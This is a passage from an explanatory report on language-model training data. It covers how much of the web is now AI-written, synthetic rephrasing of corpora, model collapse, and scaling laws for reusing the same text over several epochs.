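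Different samples explain more of the gap between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues analysed only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded about 42 per cent of the pages in the archive. If the excluded pages contain no AI-written text, the English figure falls from 33 per cent of the analysed pages to about 19 per cent of all pages. The Pew study used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which includes boilerplate that may cause the detector to miss some AI-written passages. The larger estimate is more relevant to building corpora, because developers also extract the main text and discard very short pages.

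The estimate still depends on a large correction for false flags. Visokay and colleagues treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a mistake, and found that the detector had wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mix English with another language. They checked this assumption by running 20,100 of the old pages through a better commercial detector, which flagged two. But if the error rate has changed even slightly since 2022, the result for mixed-language pages, which make up a quarter of the sample, would shift considerably. The published 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent seems too narrow to cover both this uncertainty and the differences in how the two teams prepared their text.

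Changes in writing style support the trend without relying on a detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. They also found that several words and phrases favoured by language models had become more common.

#### Is the share still rising?

Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles rose to 48 per cent within two years of ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. It used three detectors and tested them on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and 6,000 it generated itself. All three had false-alarm rates and average miss rates below 2 per cent. But the generated articles came from simple instructions, so the miss rate could be much higher for text that someone has edited.

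Visokay and colleagues found that growth across all pages had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. A levelling-off in new articles could not by itself produce this. If a fraction u of pages gives way to new ones each year, and language models write a share n of the new ones, the overall share p changes each year by

u × (n − p)

If u and n were constant, p would grow more slowly as it approached n. Its growth has instead accelerated, which suggests that AI-written text is still spreading on other kinds of page, such as product descriptions and company sites, or that owners are using AI to revise older pages. If growth continued at 8.1 points a year, half of all pages with substantial text would contain AI-written or AI-edited passages by late 2029.

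The increase is concentrated in the less prominent parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on links. AI-written text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5 per cent in the least central group, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was 29.5 per cent on commercial .com addresses and about 6 per cent on the sites of American universities and government bodies.

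A larger crawl may bring in less human writing on rare subjects than hoped, because AI-written text is most common on the kind of small site that covers them. Some of the central sites with the least AI-written text are news sites that restrict crawlers.

### Search results and quality filters

Search engines seem to keep much of this material out of their top results. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14 per cent of the articles as AI-written, and only 7 per cent of those ranked first. The detector wrongly flags about 4.2 per cent of human-written articles and misses 0.6 per cent of AI-written ones, so the same correction as before lowers the 14 per cent to about 10. By then, close to half of newly published articles were AI-written by Graphite's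 estimate, although search results also include many older pages.

The filters that developers use may be less effective at removing AI-written text. Classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's give high scores to clear, informative prose, which language models write easily. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of text that people make to disrupt AI training, found that such classifiers could not reliably separate generated pages from genuine ones and sometimes scored the generated ones higher. Ordinary AI-written pages are usually better written than pages made to disrupt training, so they could well pass more often.

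Developers could instead use a detector as a filter. At the error rates above, removing every page that Open Pangram flags would lower the AI-written share of English pages from 33 to about 13 per cent, but would also remove 4.5 per cent of the human-written pages. Visokay and colleagues processed 30 pages a second, so a corpus of 1.4 billion documents, roughly the size of TxT360, would take about 13,000 hours of computing, far less than the millions of hours a large training run needs. But detectors may become less reliable as models improve.

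### Are newer crawls worse for training?

Developers who distrust recent pages can leave them out. Common Crawl's older snapshots remain available, although some publishers, including the New York Times, have asked it to remove their pages. A corpus of pages from before 2023 would contain very little AI-written text, but it would not cover later events, so developers would have to add some recent text.

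AI-written pages may not be bad training material. Penedo and colleagues trained two small models on about 27 billion tokens from each snapshot in FineWeb. Some of the most recent snapshots gave the best results, even though phrases typical of chatbots had become much more common in them since early 2023. They concluded only that AI-written text didn't seem to do much harm, not that it had caused the improvement. Their newest snapshot dates from spring 2024, when Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 7 per cent of .com pages had AI-written text. That share has since quadrupled, so the result is weak evidence about a crawl from 2026. Snapshots also differ in which sites they cover, so a fairer test would compare pages on the same subjects with and without AI-written text.

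Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were more alike in content than other pages, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. A score of 1 means identical, so most AI-written pages still have little in common. The researchers found no significant rise in factual errors in months with more AI-written text, but with only 33 months to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also raise the possibility of model collapse, in which models deteriorate after repeated training on other models' output.

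Suppose crawlers lose access to 10 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion usable tokens that a complete archive might gain each year, and language models write 35 to 50 per cent of the rest. That would leave between 4.5 and 6 trillion accessible tokens a year written by people. At that rate, adding 100 trillion tokens of new human writing would take around twenty years, so most of any large increase would have to come from older pages.

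## Can models write the missing text?

People may need around twenty years to write another 100 trillion usable tokens, but language models could generate that many in weeks. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to generate 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens would take 3 million chip-hours, or about two weeks on 10,000 chips. The Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026), in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, puts the rental price of such a chip at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the job would cost less than $10 million. It is harder to get synthetic text (text written by models) to add something that the corpus lacks.

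### Where does the information come from?

In rephrasing, a model restates an existing document in another style or format. The facts come from the document, so rephrasing adds new wording but no new subjects. New formats can still be useful. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) found in *BeyondWeb* that conversational formats such as question-and-answer forums make up less than 4 per cent of ordinary web text, although people mostly use language models through conversation.

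A developer can also give a model only a topic and ask for a textbook chapter or a story. The result may explain the subject better than any single web page, but its information comes mostly from what the model learned in training, including the model's mistakes. Microsoft's Phi-1, a 2023 model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 6 billion tokens of filtered text and code from the web and about 1 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and exercises. It solved 50.6 per cent of the programming problems in a test called HumanEval, a result Tramel compares to those of models ten times larger. Cosmopedia, an open imitation of this approach, has 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, but only about 27 billion tokens. Tramel argues that the method can't reach trillions of tokens because nobody can list everything a model ought to know.

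Much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may come from condensing what the web already contains. *BeyondWeb* compares models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. A model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5 per cent on 14 benchmarks. Replacing the second pass with synthetic textbooks from Cosmopedia raised the average to 47.1 per cent, and replacing it with plain summaries of the same web pages raised it to 46.7 per cent.

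A third method is to generate problems whose answers a program can check. Nvidia has had a model translate Python programs into C++, and running both versions shows whether they behave alike. For Phi-4, a later Microsoft model, developers started with existing code, had a model write the problem that the code solves, and kept only the pairs that matched. Running a program can give a result that is in neither the source documents nor the generator's parameters, so this method can add correct solutions that nobody has written down. The supply is unlimited in principle, but only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Nvidia's collection of synthetic code has 340 billion tokens, about 2 per cent as many as FineWeb.

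### One document, rephrased step by step

Tramel illustrates rephrasing with a sentence about electricity in California. The steps below extend his example with two of the formats that Niklaus and colleagues tested.

1. A developer picks a page. It reports that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power.
2. A small model receives the page with an instruction to restate it. In Tramel's version, "solar power supplied close to 20% of that output". The wording is new, but the state, the year and both quantities are the same.
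3. The model receives the page again with an instruction to turn it into a list of questions and answers. One entry might ask what share of California's electricity came from solar power in 2019.
4. Another instruction asks for a mathematical problem with a worked solution. The model might multiply 285 by 0.2 and conclude that solar plants generated about 57 terawatt-hours. The page doesn't state this figure, but it follows from the page.
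5. A program compares each version with the source. The developer adds the versions that pass to the corpus and keeps the original.

The comparison with the source is important because small models often generate false or unsupported text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model to turn 1,000 web documents into questions and answers or similar formats. Only 34.8 per cent of the results were faithful to the source, and 57.0 per cent had wrong or unsupported answers. Training the model with a reward for faithful output raised the faithful share to 96.1 per cent. These figures are approximate because a small language model with an accuracy of about 95 per cent judged the results.

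### Rephrasing compared with repetition

The first large trial of rephrasing was WRAP in 2024, which used the open model Mistral-7B to rewrite pages from C4 in four styles. According to Tramel, a training run with 85 billion rephrased tokens worked about as well as one with 300 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Nvidia applied rephrasing to trillions of tokens in Nemotron-CC. It prompted models to write varied questions and answers, condensed versions, textbook-like passages, encyclopaedic prose and lists of facts. The rephrased text enlarged the corpus by 43 per cent.

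*BeyondWeb*, a paper from DatologyAI, tests the part of this synthetic text that came from high-quality pages. DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, either all from RedPajama or 60 per cent from RedPajama and 40 per cent synthetic. The average score was 56.6 per cent with RedPajama alone, 61.1 per cent with Nvidia's text in the mixture, and 63.7 per cent with DatologyAI's own rephrased text instead. These gains don't come from rephrasing alone, because both synthetic sets started from better pages than RedPajama, which has had little filtering. DatologyAI sells data curation, so independent tests would be more convincing.

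A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about growing a corpus, because it limits how much real text each model gets. The models again had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average on 14 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, used twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, used once | 46.2 |
| 10 billion tokens of web text and a model's continuations of web pages | 46.2 |
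| 10 billion tokens of good web text and rephrased ordinary pages | 48.6 |
| 10 billion tokens of good web text and rephrased versions of the same pages | 49.2 |

Rephrasing the same pages gave a better score than adding 10 billion tokens of new web text. The rephrased pages cannot contain more facts than the new text unless the generator added them. They probably helped mainly by presenting information more densely and in formats closer to those of the benchmarks, many of which consist of short questions. A benchmark score can therefore rise without the corpus becoming broader.

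Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared rephrasing with repetition for its model Kimi K2. According to Tramel's summary, training once on each of ten rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one rephrasing. This supports using rephrasing instead of extra passes over the same text, but it doesn't show how ten rephrasings would compare with ten new documents.

### How much of a corpus can be synthetic?

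If a share s of a corpus is synthetic, the whole corpus is larger than its original text by a factor of

F = 1/(1 − s)

A corpus grows to about 1.4 times its original size if synthetic text makes up 30 per cent of the result, and doubles if it makes up 50 per cent. To grow a corpus tenfold with synthetic text alone, 90 per cent of the result would have to be synthetic.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens to find the best share of synthetic text. They combined Common Crawl text with pages rephrased in polished prose or as questions and answers, or with textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords. They measured the models' loss on 14 English parts of the Pile and on Wikipedia articles.

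Training only on rephrased text was no better than training on Common Crawl, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. Mixtures did much better. In the larger runs, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds Common Crawl reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30 per cent. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose in larger ones.

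The speed-up is probably smaller for a developer who already has a good corpus, because Kang and colleagues used Common Crawl text with no quality filtering, and rephrasing messy pages in clean prose partly substitutes for filtering. High shares of synthetic text also worked less well for larger models. When Kang and colleagues held the data at 50 billion tokens and extrapolated to larger models, a mixture with two thirds rephrased text fell slightly behind one with one third.

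Niklaus and colleagues started with better text and found that a higher share of rewritten text worked best. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. Half of each mixture came from FineWeb pages rated highly for educational value, and the other half from pages of the same kind rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Training text | Average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Highly rated FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
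| DCLM's filtered web text only | 13.8 |
| Mixture with encyclopaedic prose | 13.1 |
| Mixture with condensed versions | 13.2 |
| Mixture with tutorials | 14.3 |
| Mixture with lists of common questions | 14.5 |
| Mixture with varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Mixture with tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Mixture with mathematical problems | 15.3 |

Every mixture did better than the FineWeb pages alone, but those with encyclopaedic prose or condensed versions did not match DCLM's ordinary web text. Changing the format helped more than polishing the prose. When the researchers varied the synthetic share from 10 to 90 per cent, all the mixtures beat DCLM's text, and shares of 60 to 80 per cent worked best. At 80 per cent, the corpus would be five times as large as its original text.

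The choice of test could explain much of the disagreement about the best share. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human writing, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks that reward finding and giving short answers. With a different generator, the table format added 18.7 points to the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, which alone raises the average over 12 benchmarks by about 1.6 points. Scores on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, fell. In all four formats tested, training only on synthetic text gave lower averages than the mixtures, mainly because of weaker results on tests like HellaSwag.

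The formula above also assumes that developers use every token once. A developer with nine synthetic tokens for each original one could use the original text four times and the synthetic text once, which would lower the synthetic share of the training run from 90 per cent to 69 per cent (9/13).

Rephrasing could also recover some of the text that filters reject. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote FineWeb pages with very low educational ratings as tutorials and mixed them with highly rated pages. A model trained on this mix scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for highly rated pages alone and 8.8 for low-rated pages alone. Yu and colleagues trained their cleaning system, ReScraper, with a similar procedure, in which a page marked for deletion was rewritten instead if it scored at least 1 out of 5 on FineWeb-Edu's scale. Rewriting rejected pages adds documents that the corpus did not have, unlike rewriting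 the same good pages again.

### Growing a corpus tenfold from the same documents

Yu and Xiong ran the closest test of the tenfold question. They gave each model only a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of text, drawn from DCLM-Baseline. One group of models trained on this text repeatedly until more training stopped helping. Another group also trained on rephrased versions from the generator that Yu and Xiong had trained to be faithful. Whenever progress stalled, they updated the generator to favour text that the model had not yet learned, and produced a new batch.

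The results are in effective tokens, the amount of new web text that would give the same average score on nine benchmarks after training on it once.

| Model | Real text (billion tokens) | Effective tokens with repetition (billion) | Effective tokens with synthetic text (billion) | Gain over repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 | 6.6 | 34.1 | 5.2-fold |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 | 15.5 | 57.4 | 3.7-fold |
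| 2 billion parameters | 4 | 21.8 | 73.9 | 3.4-fold |

By this measure, 4 billion real tokens were equivalent to 73.9 billion, more than the tenfold increase the model was missing. However, the gain over repetition shrank as the models grew. The differences in benchmark scores are also smaller than one might expect from the token counts. The largest model scored 54.5 per cent with repetition, 58.6 with synthetic text and 57.8 with 69.9 billion tokens of new text. A model this far past its compute-optimal amount of text improves slowly, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large number of tokens.

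The synthetic text replaced new web text well on some tests but not on others. With synthetic text, the largest model scored 47.3 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 41.7 with new web text. Its HellaSwag score was lower, at 53.9 compared with 56.5. Yu and Xiong steered the generator with a reference collection of tasks written as instructions, which probably favours question answering.

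In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested variety more strictly by measuring the model's loss on web text it had not seen. They started with 164,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, and trained models with 300 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, rephrased each document up to 32 times. The researchers tuned the number of passes and the mixture separately for each amount of synthetic text.

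With real text alone, the best loss was 3.55. It fell steadily as they added rephrasings and levelled off at 3.41 with 32 per document. From their scaling law, they estimated that a model without rephrasing would need 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. The original documents averaged 1,243 tokens and the rephrasings 708, so the enlarged corpus was

(1,243 + 32 × 708) ÷ 1,243 ≈ 19

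times the size of the original. Sixteen rephrasings would already have made it ten times as large. Since the loss had not stopped falling at that point, a tenfold increase was worth at most 1.48 times as much real text.

Arranging the synthetic text differently helped somewhat. Putting all versions of a document one after another, with the original last, raised the gain from 1.48-fold to 1.64-fold. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting a model's explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80-fold. Neither arrangement had clearly levelled off at 32 generations per document, so more generations might help, but both gains remain far below tenfold.

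The generator might also add knowledge, because Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more than 200 million tokens. If this were the main source of the gains, larger generators should produce much better training text. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no further improvement. In *BeyondWeb*, generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to average scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 per cent, so the gains shrank as the generators grew. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit beyond 1 billion parameters, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. Rephrasing therefore seems to depend more on the generator's ability to follow instructions than on its knowledge, but these results don't rule out a small contribution from the latter.

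Gains also levelled off in other settings. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes further training of an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic text about a fixed set of documents. As the text grew to 700 million tokens, the improvement flattened for every existing method tested, even with a stronger generator. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) introduces SynthLLM, which turns web documents into material for mathematical reasoning. According to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), its gains plateau near 300 billion synthetic tokens (only 2 per cent of the size of FineWeb) for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with larger models reaching the plateau with fewer tokens.

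#### Does synthetic text become repetitive?

A generator can write millions of documents that share the same structure, which Niklaus and colleagues call template collapse. They collected 10,000 mathematical problems from each of several small generators and found that 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same label, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's answers had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's. But SmolLM2's text was better for training, with an average score of 16.6 across four formats, compared with 14.5 for Qwen 3's. Variety is only one possible reason, because SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks.

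Rephrasing can also make content more ordinary. Yu and Xiong grouped 500 documents into eight clusters by meaning and checked whether the rephrased versions stayed in the same clusters. An untrained generator kept 42.2 per cent in their original clusters, while the generator trained to be faithful kept 99.2 per cent. The untrained generator's text was also more predictable than the web text and lacked its unusual passages. Training reduced this difference but did not remove it.

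Varied instructions delay the point at which extra text stops helping. In *BeyondWeb*, models trained on a single question-and-answer style gained early and then levelled off relative to ordinary web text, while models trained on many styles kept improving. Tramel describes a 2025 experiment in which Lin and others rewrote material as timelines, concept maps and memory aids. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the result matched Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at recalling rare facts. Such rewriting can help a model learn a rare fact that the source contains, but it usually won't supply one that the source lacks. Kazdan and colleagues found that the variety of meaning in synthetic text scales poorly with volume, and they recommend building variety in from the start.

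### Model collapse

Training models on the output of other models can cause a more serious problem. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and others (2024) trained a model, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. As Tramel describes the design, each generation's output replaced the data before it. The models first lost rare cases, and then their output became more and more alike.

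A simple calculation shows why rare cases go first. Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 covers a rare subject, and a model reproduces the proportions of the corpus perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new documents, the probability that none of them covers the subject is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on these new documents, it cannot recover the subject. There is about an 84 per cent chance that the subject will have disappeared after ten generations. A subject that started with 100 documents will almost certainly survive. Real models lose rare cases faster if they also favour typical wording and subjects.

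Gerstgrasser and others (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can avoid the collapse by keeping the real text and adding synthetic text to it. In the example, the original document then stays in the corpus. After nine rounds of adding 1,000 synthetic documents each, the real ones make up only a tenth of the corpus, but the corpus still includes every subject they cover.

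Other researchers have argued that even a little synthetic text is harmful. Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and others in which making just 1 per cent of the training data synthetic led to collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. The larger experiments by Kang and colleagues don't support such a general conclusion. Models trained on rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, and training on mixtures that included it gave a lower projected minimum loss than training on Common Crawl alone. Textbook-style text raised the loss in many subjects, especially in small runs, as the theory of collapse would predict. However, Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so they could not detect damage that builds up over repeated rounds.

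Current practice is much closer to the setup in Gerstgrasser and others. Developers keep the original pages, add rephrased versions and can return to old crawls whenever they build a new corpus. The main risk is in new material, since AI-written pages are replacing some human writing on the live web. A developer who relied only on recent crawls would move closer to the setup in Shumailov and others, though many people would still be adding new text. Many generators were also trained partly on earlier models' output, so the style of a rephrased page can be several generations removed from human writing even when its facts come directly from a human source.

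### How much of today's training data is synthetic?

A few developers disclose enough to calculate a share. The last column divides the total by the part that is not synthetic.

| Training set | Total (trillion tokens) | Synthetic (trillion tokens) | Synthetic share | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 12 | 1.2 | 10% | 1.1-fold |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 1.9 | 30% | 1.4-fold |
| Trinity Large | 17 | Over 8 | Nearly 50% | 1.9-fold |

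The figure for K2-V2 counts only its generated questions and answers and assumes that the developers used each once. Phi-4 is harder to compare because its developers used the synthetic text many times. Tramel puts that text at about 400 billion tokens, and with repeats it made up about 40 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used in training. The sets in the table are not a representative sample, because developers who invest heavily in synthetic text have more reason to publish the amount.

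Synthetic text is also common in models whose developers haven't published its share of the training data. According to Tramel, trillions of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are synthetic. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it. Even in Trinity Large, which has the highest share in the table, synthetic text slightly less than doubled the training data.

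## How far can the same text be used again?

Developers can also get more out of a corpus by training on it more than once. This takes more compute but no new pages or text generator. Extra epochs can't teach a model about subjects the corpus lacks, but one pass may leave a lot unlearned. Several teams have tried to write a formula for the value of repeated text, and they disagree about when repetition stops helping.

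### The 2023 law

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,500 epochs. Under the Chinchilla law, a model trained on only 100 million unique tokens should have about 7 million parameters and see the data once. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs gave the lowest loss, less than half that of the smaller model, but took about 7,000 times the compute.

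To describe such runs, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data. If U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of epochs after the first, the effective data is

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−r/R\*))

The constant R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the best fit was about 15. The formula approximates a geometric sum, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes out: each pass over the text is worth a fixed percentage less than the pass before. For four epochs, r is 3 and

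D′ = U + 15U·(1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7U

so the repeated text is worth nearly as much as new text. For forty epochs,

D′ = U + 15U·(1 − e^(−39/15)) ≈ 14.9U

TxT360 contains 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct English web text. Training on them for four epochs would be equivalent to training on about 16 trillion new tokens. Forty epochs would be equivalent to about 65 trillion, although the model would have to process 176 trillion. By this formula, a developer could get the equivalent of a tenfold larger corpus from about 15 epochs, but could never get more than 16 times the original.

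The experiments support the formula for a small number of epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. On 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters did about as well after up to four epochs as after one. Replacing half of the text with Python code did no harm on these tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggest doubling a corpus with code and then using it four times, which would give eight times as many training tokens with little harm to performance. They did not test the two steps together.

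The formula fails when repetition makes a model worse, because D′ always grows with r and so the predicted loss always falls. In practice, a model can overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and acknowledge that their law doesn't cover this. Overfitting can even leave a model worse than if it had seen the text only once. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss. No value of R\* can reproduce this, because D′ is never smaller than U.

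### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + r))^β + P·r·N/U

The penalty doubles if a developer doubles the number of extra epochs or the size of the model, or halves the unique text. The constant P depends on how the developer trains the model. A version with more constants fits better, and in it the penalty grows with about the 1.7th power of r, so each extra epoch does more damage than the last.

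Their grid covers models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, and up to 16 epochs. But the runs that repeat data use at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. On these runs, the simple formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula.

A law that fits well can still lead to a poor choice of model, so Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models that each law predicted would be best for a given amount of text and compute. The table gives their perplexity on new text, with the number of parameters and epochs in brackets.

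| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 25.31 (280 million, 12) | 23.91 (500 million, 7) | 22.90 (700 million, 5) |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 18.95 (390 million, 8) | 18.65 (550 million, 6) | 18.48 (700 million, 5) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20.44 (700 million, 10) | 19.34 (950 million, 7) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3) |

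With 500 million tokens, doubling the compute made the models worse if the developer followed either of the older laws. It helped only when the extra compute went into a much larger model and fewer epochs.

This advice may seem odd, since larger models overfit more. But with fixed compute, a larger model also trains for fewer epochs. Compute is C = 6NU(1 + r), so r·N equals C/(6U) − N, and the penalty becomes

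P·(C/(6U²) − N/U)

which falls slightly as N grows. In the more detailed version, the penalty grows faster with epochs than with model size, so the advantage of a larger model is greater.

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the 2023 analysis's use of the Chinchilla constants, which came from another team's training runs. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, the 2023 formula also favoured larger models. This does not fully resolve the disagreement, because Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice directly with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, several hundred times the compute of the tests in the table. Their recommended model had 27 per cent fewer parameters than the one calculated from the Chinchilla law and reached a lower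 loss.

#### Weight decay

P depends strongly on weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70 per cent, from 0.0231 to 0.0071.

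For a model of 700 million parameters and 500 million unique tokens, the simple formula predicts the lowest loss at about 6 epochs with the usual weight decay and about 11 with stronger weight decay. Strong weight decay raised the loss of models that trained for only one epoch. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts that strong weight decay becomes worthwhile above about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 23.13 to 20.34.

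#### Stopping before the loss rises

A developer who sees the loss rising can stop and keep the best version of the model so far. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, therefore fit the lowest loss that a run reaches instead of its final loss. If T is the total number of training tokens and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

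The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. The overfitting part depends on model size and the amount of unique text, but not on the number of epochs, so under this law extra epochs can waste compute but never make the result worse. Bryant and Liu compared the law with five others on language models, image recognition and a physics simulation. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests of predicting runs with more compute or data. It differs from Lovelace and colleagues' law partly because the two predict different losses, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

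### Measuring the value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong avoid assuming a formula for the value of repeated text. For each model size, they trained a series of models once on different amounts of new text and recorded the losses. They could then look up how much new text would give the same loss as a repeated run. If that amount is U_eq, and D is the total number of training tokens, the average value of a repeated token is

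(U_eq − U)/(D − U)

In one example, a model with 59 million parameters trained twice on 25 billion tokens. It reached the same loss as a model trained once on an estimated 46.2 billion tokens, so the second epoch was worth (46.2 − 25)/25, or 0.85, times as much as an epoch of new text. Such estimates can be imprecise because the loss changes slowly after this much training. Here, an error of 0.002 in measuring the loss could put the value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

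Their main grid has models with 23 to 361 million parameters and between 5 and 300 training tokens per parameter. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of new text at every budget. The value of further epochs depended on the number of tokens per parameter. With 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens was zero or less by the eighth epoch, while with 300 it was still about 0.65. It fell to half after approximately

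2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs

The table shows this calculation for a compute-optimal budget of 20 tokens per parameter and for a heavily overtrained model. At the half-value point, each extra epoch has added half a corpus on average, so 5.5 epochs are worth 1 + 4.5/2, or about 3.3 times the unique text.

| Training tokens per parameter | Epochs until the average value halves | Worth of the text at that point | Worth by the 2023 formula |
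|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 3.3 times | 4.9 times |
| 300 | 10.6 | 5.8 times | 8.1 times |

The direct measurements were slightly lower than 5.5 for small budgets, at 4.0 to 5.3 epochs. By either method, four epochs are clearly worthwhile, but Chai and Xiong's results are much less encouraging about matching a corpus ten times larger.

They also compared repeated runs with runs of the same length on new text. The increase in loss was about

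0.0203·(r·N/U)^1.07

in bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The exponent is close to 1, so this is nearly the same as Lovelace and colleagues' simple penalty. At 4 bytes per token, the constant corresponds to a P of about 0.056, more than twice the value that Lovelace and colleagues found with ordinary weight decay. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay at all, which probably explains part of the difference.

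### Does a larger model tolerate fewer epochs?

How far the same text can be reused depends on whether the corpus grows with the model. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens and found that larger models reached their lowest loss sooner.

| Parameters | Epochs at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
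| 2 billion | 3.6 |

In another experiment, every model was trained on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 as the models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

The ratio N/U explains both results. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and keeps the same corpus, N/U rises tenfold, and one extra epoch carries about the same penalty as ten did before. If the corpus also grows tenfold, N/U stays the same. Earlier studies seemed to conflict because some fixed the corpus and others let it grow. Developers who have run out of new text are working with a fixed corpus, so each larger model would get less from repetition than the last.

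Training on more tokens per parameter, by contrast, reduces the harm from repetition, because for a given number of epochs the model sees more unique text for each parameter. A small, overtrained model can therefore reuse its corpus more times than a large, compute-optimal one.

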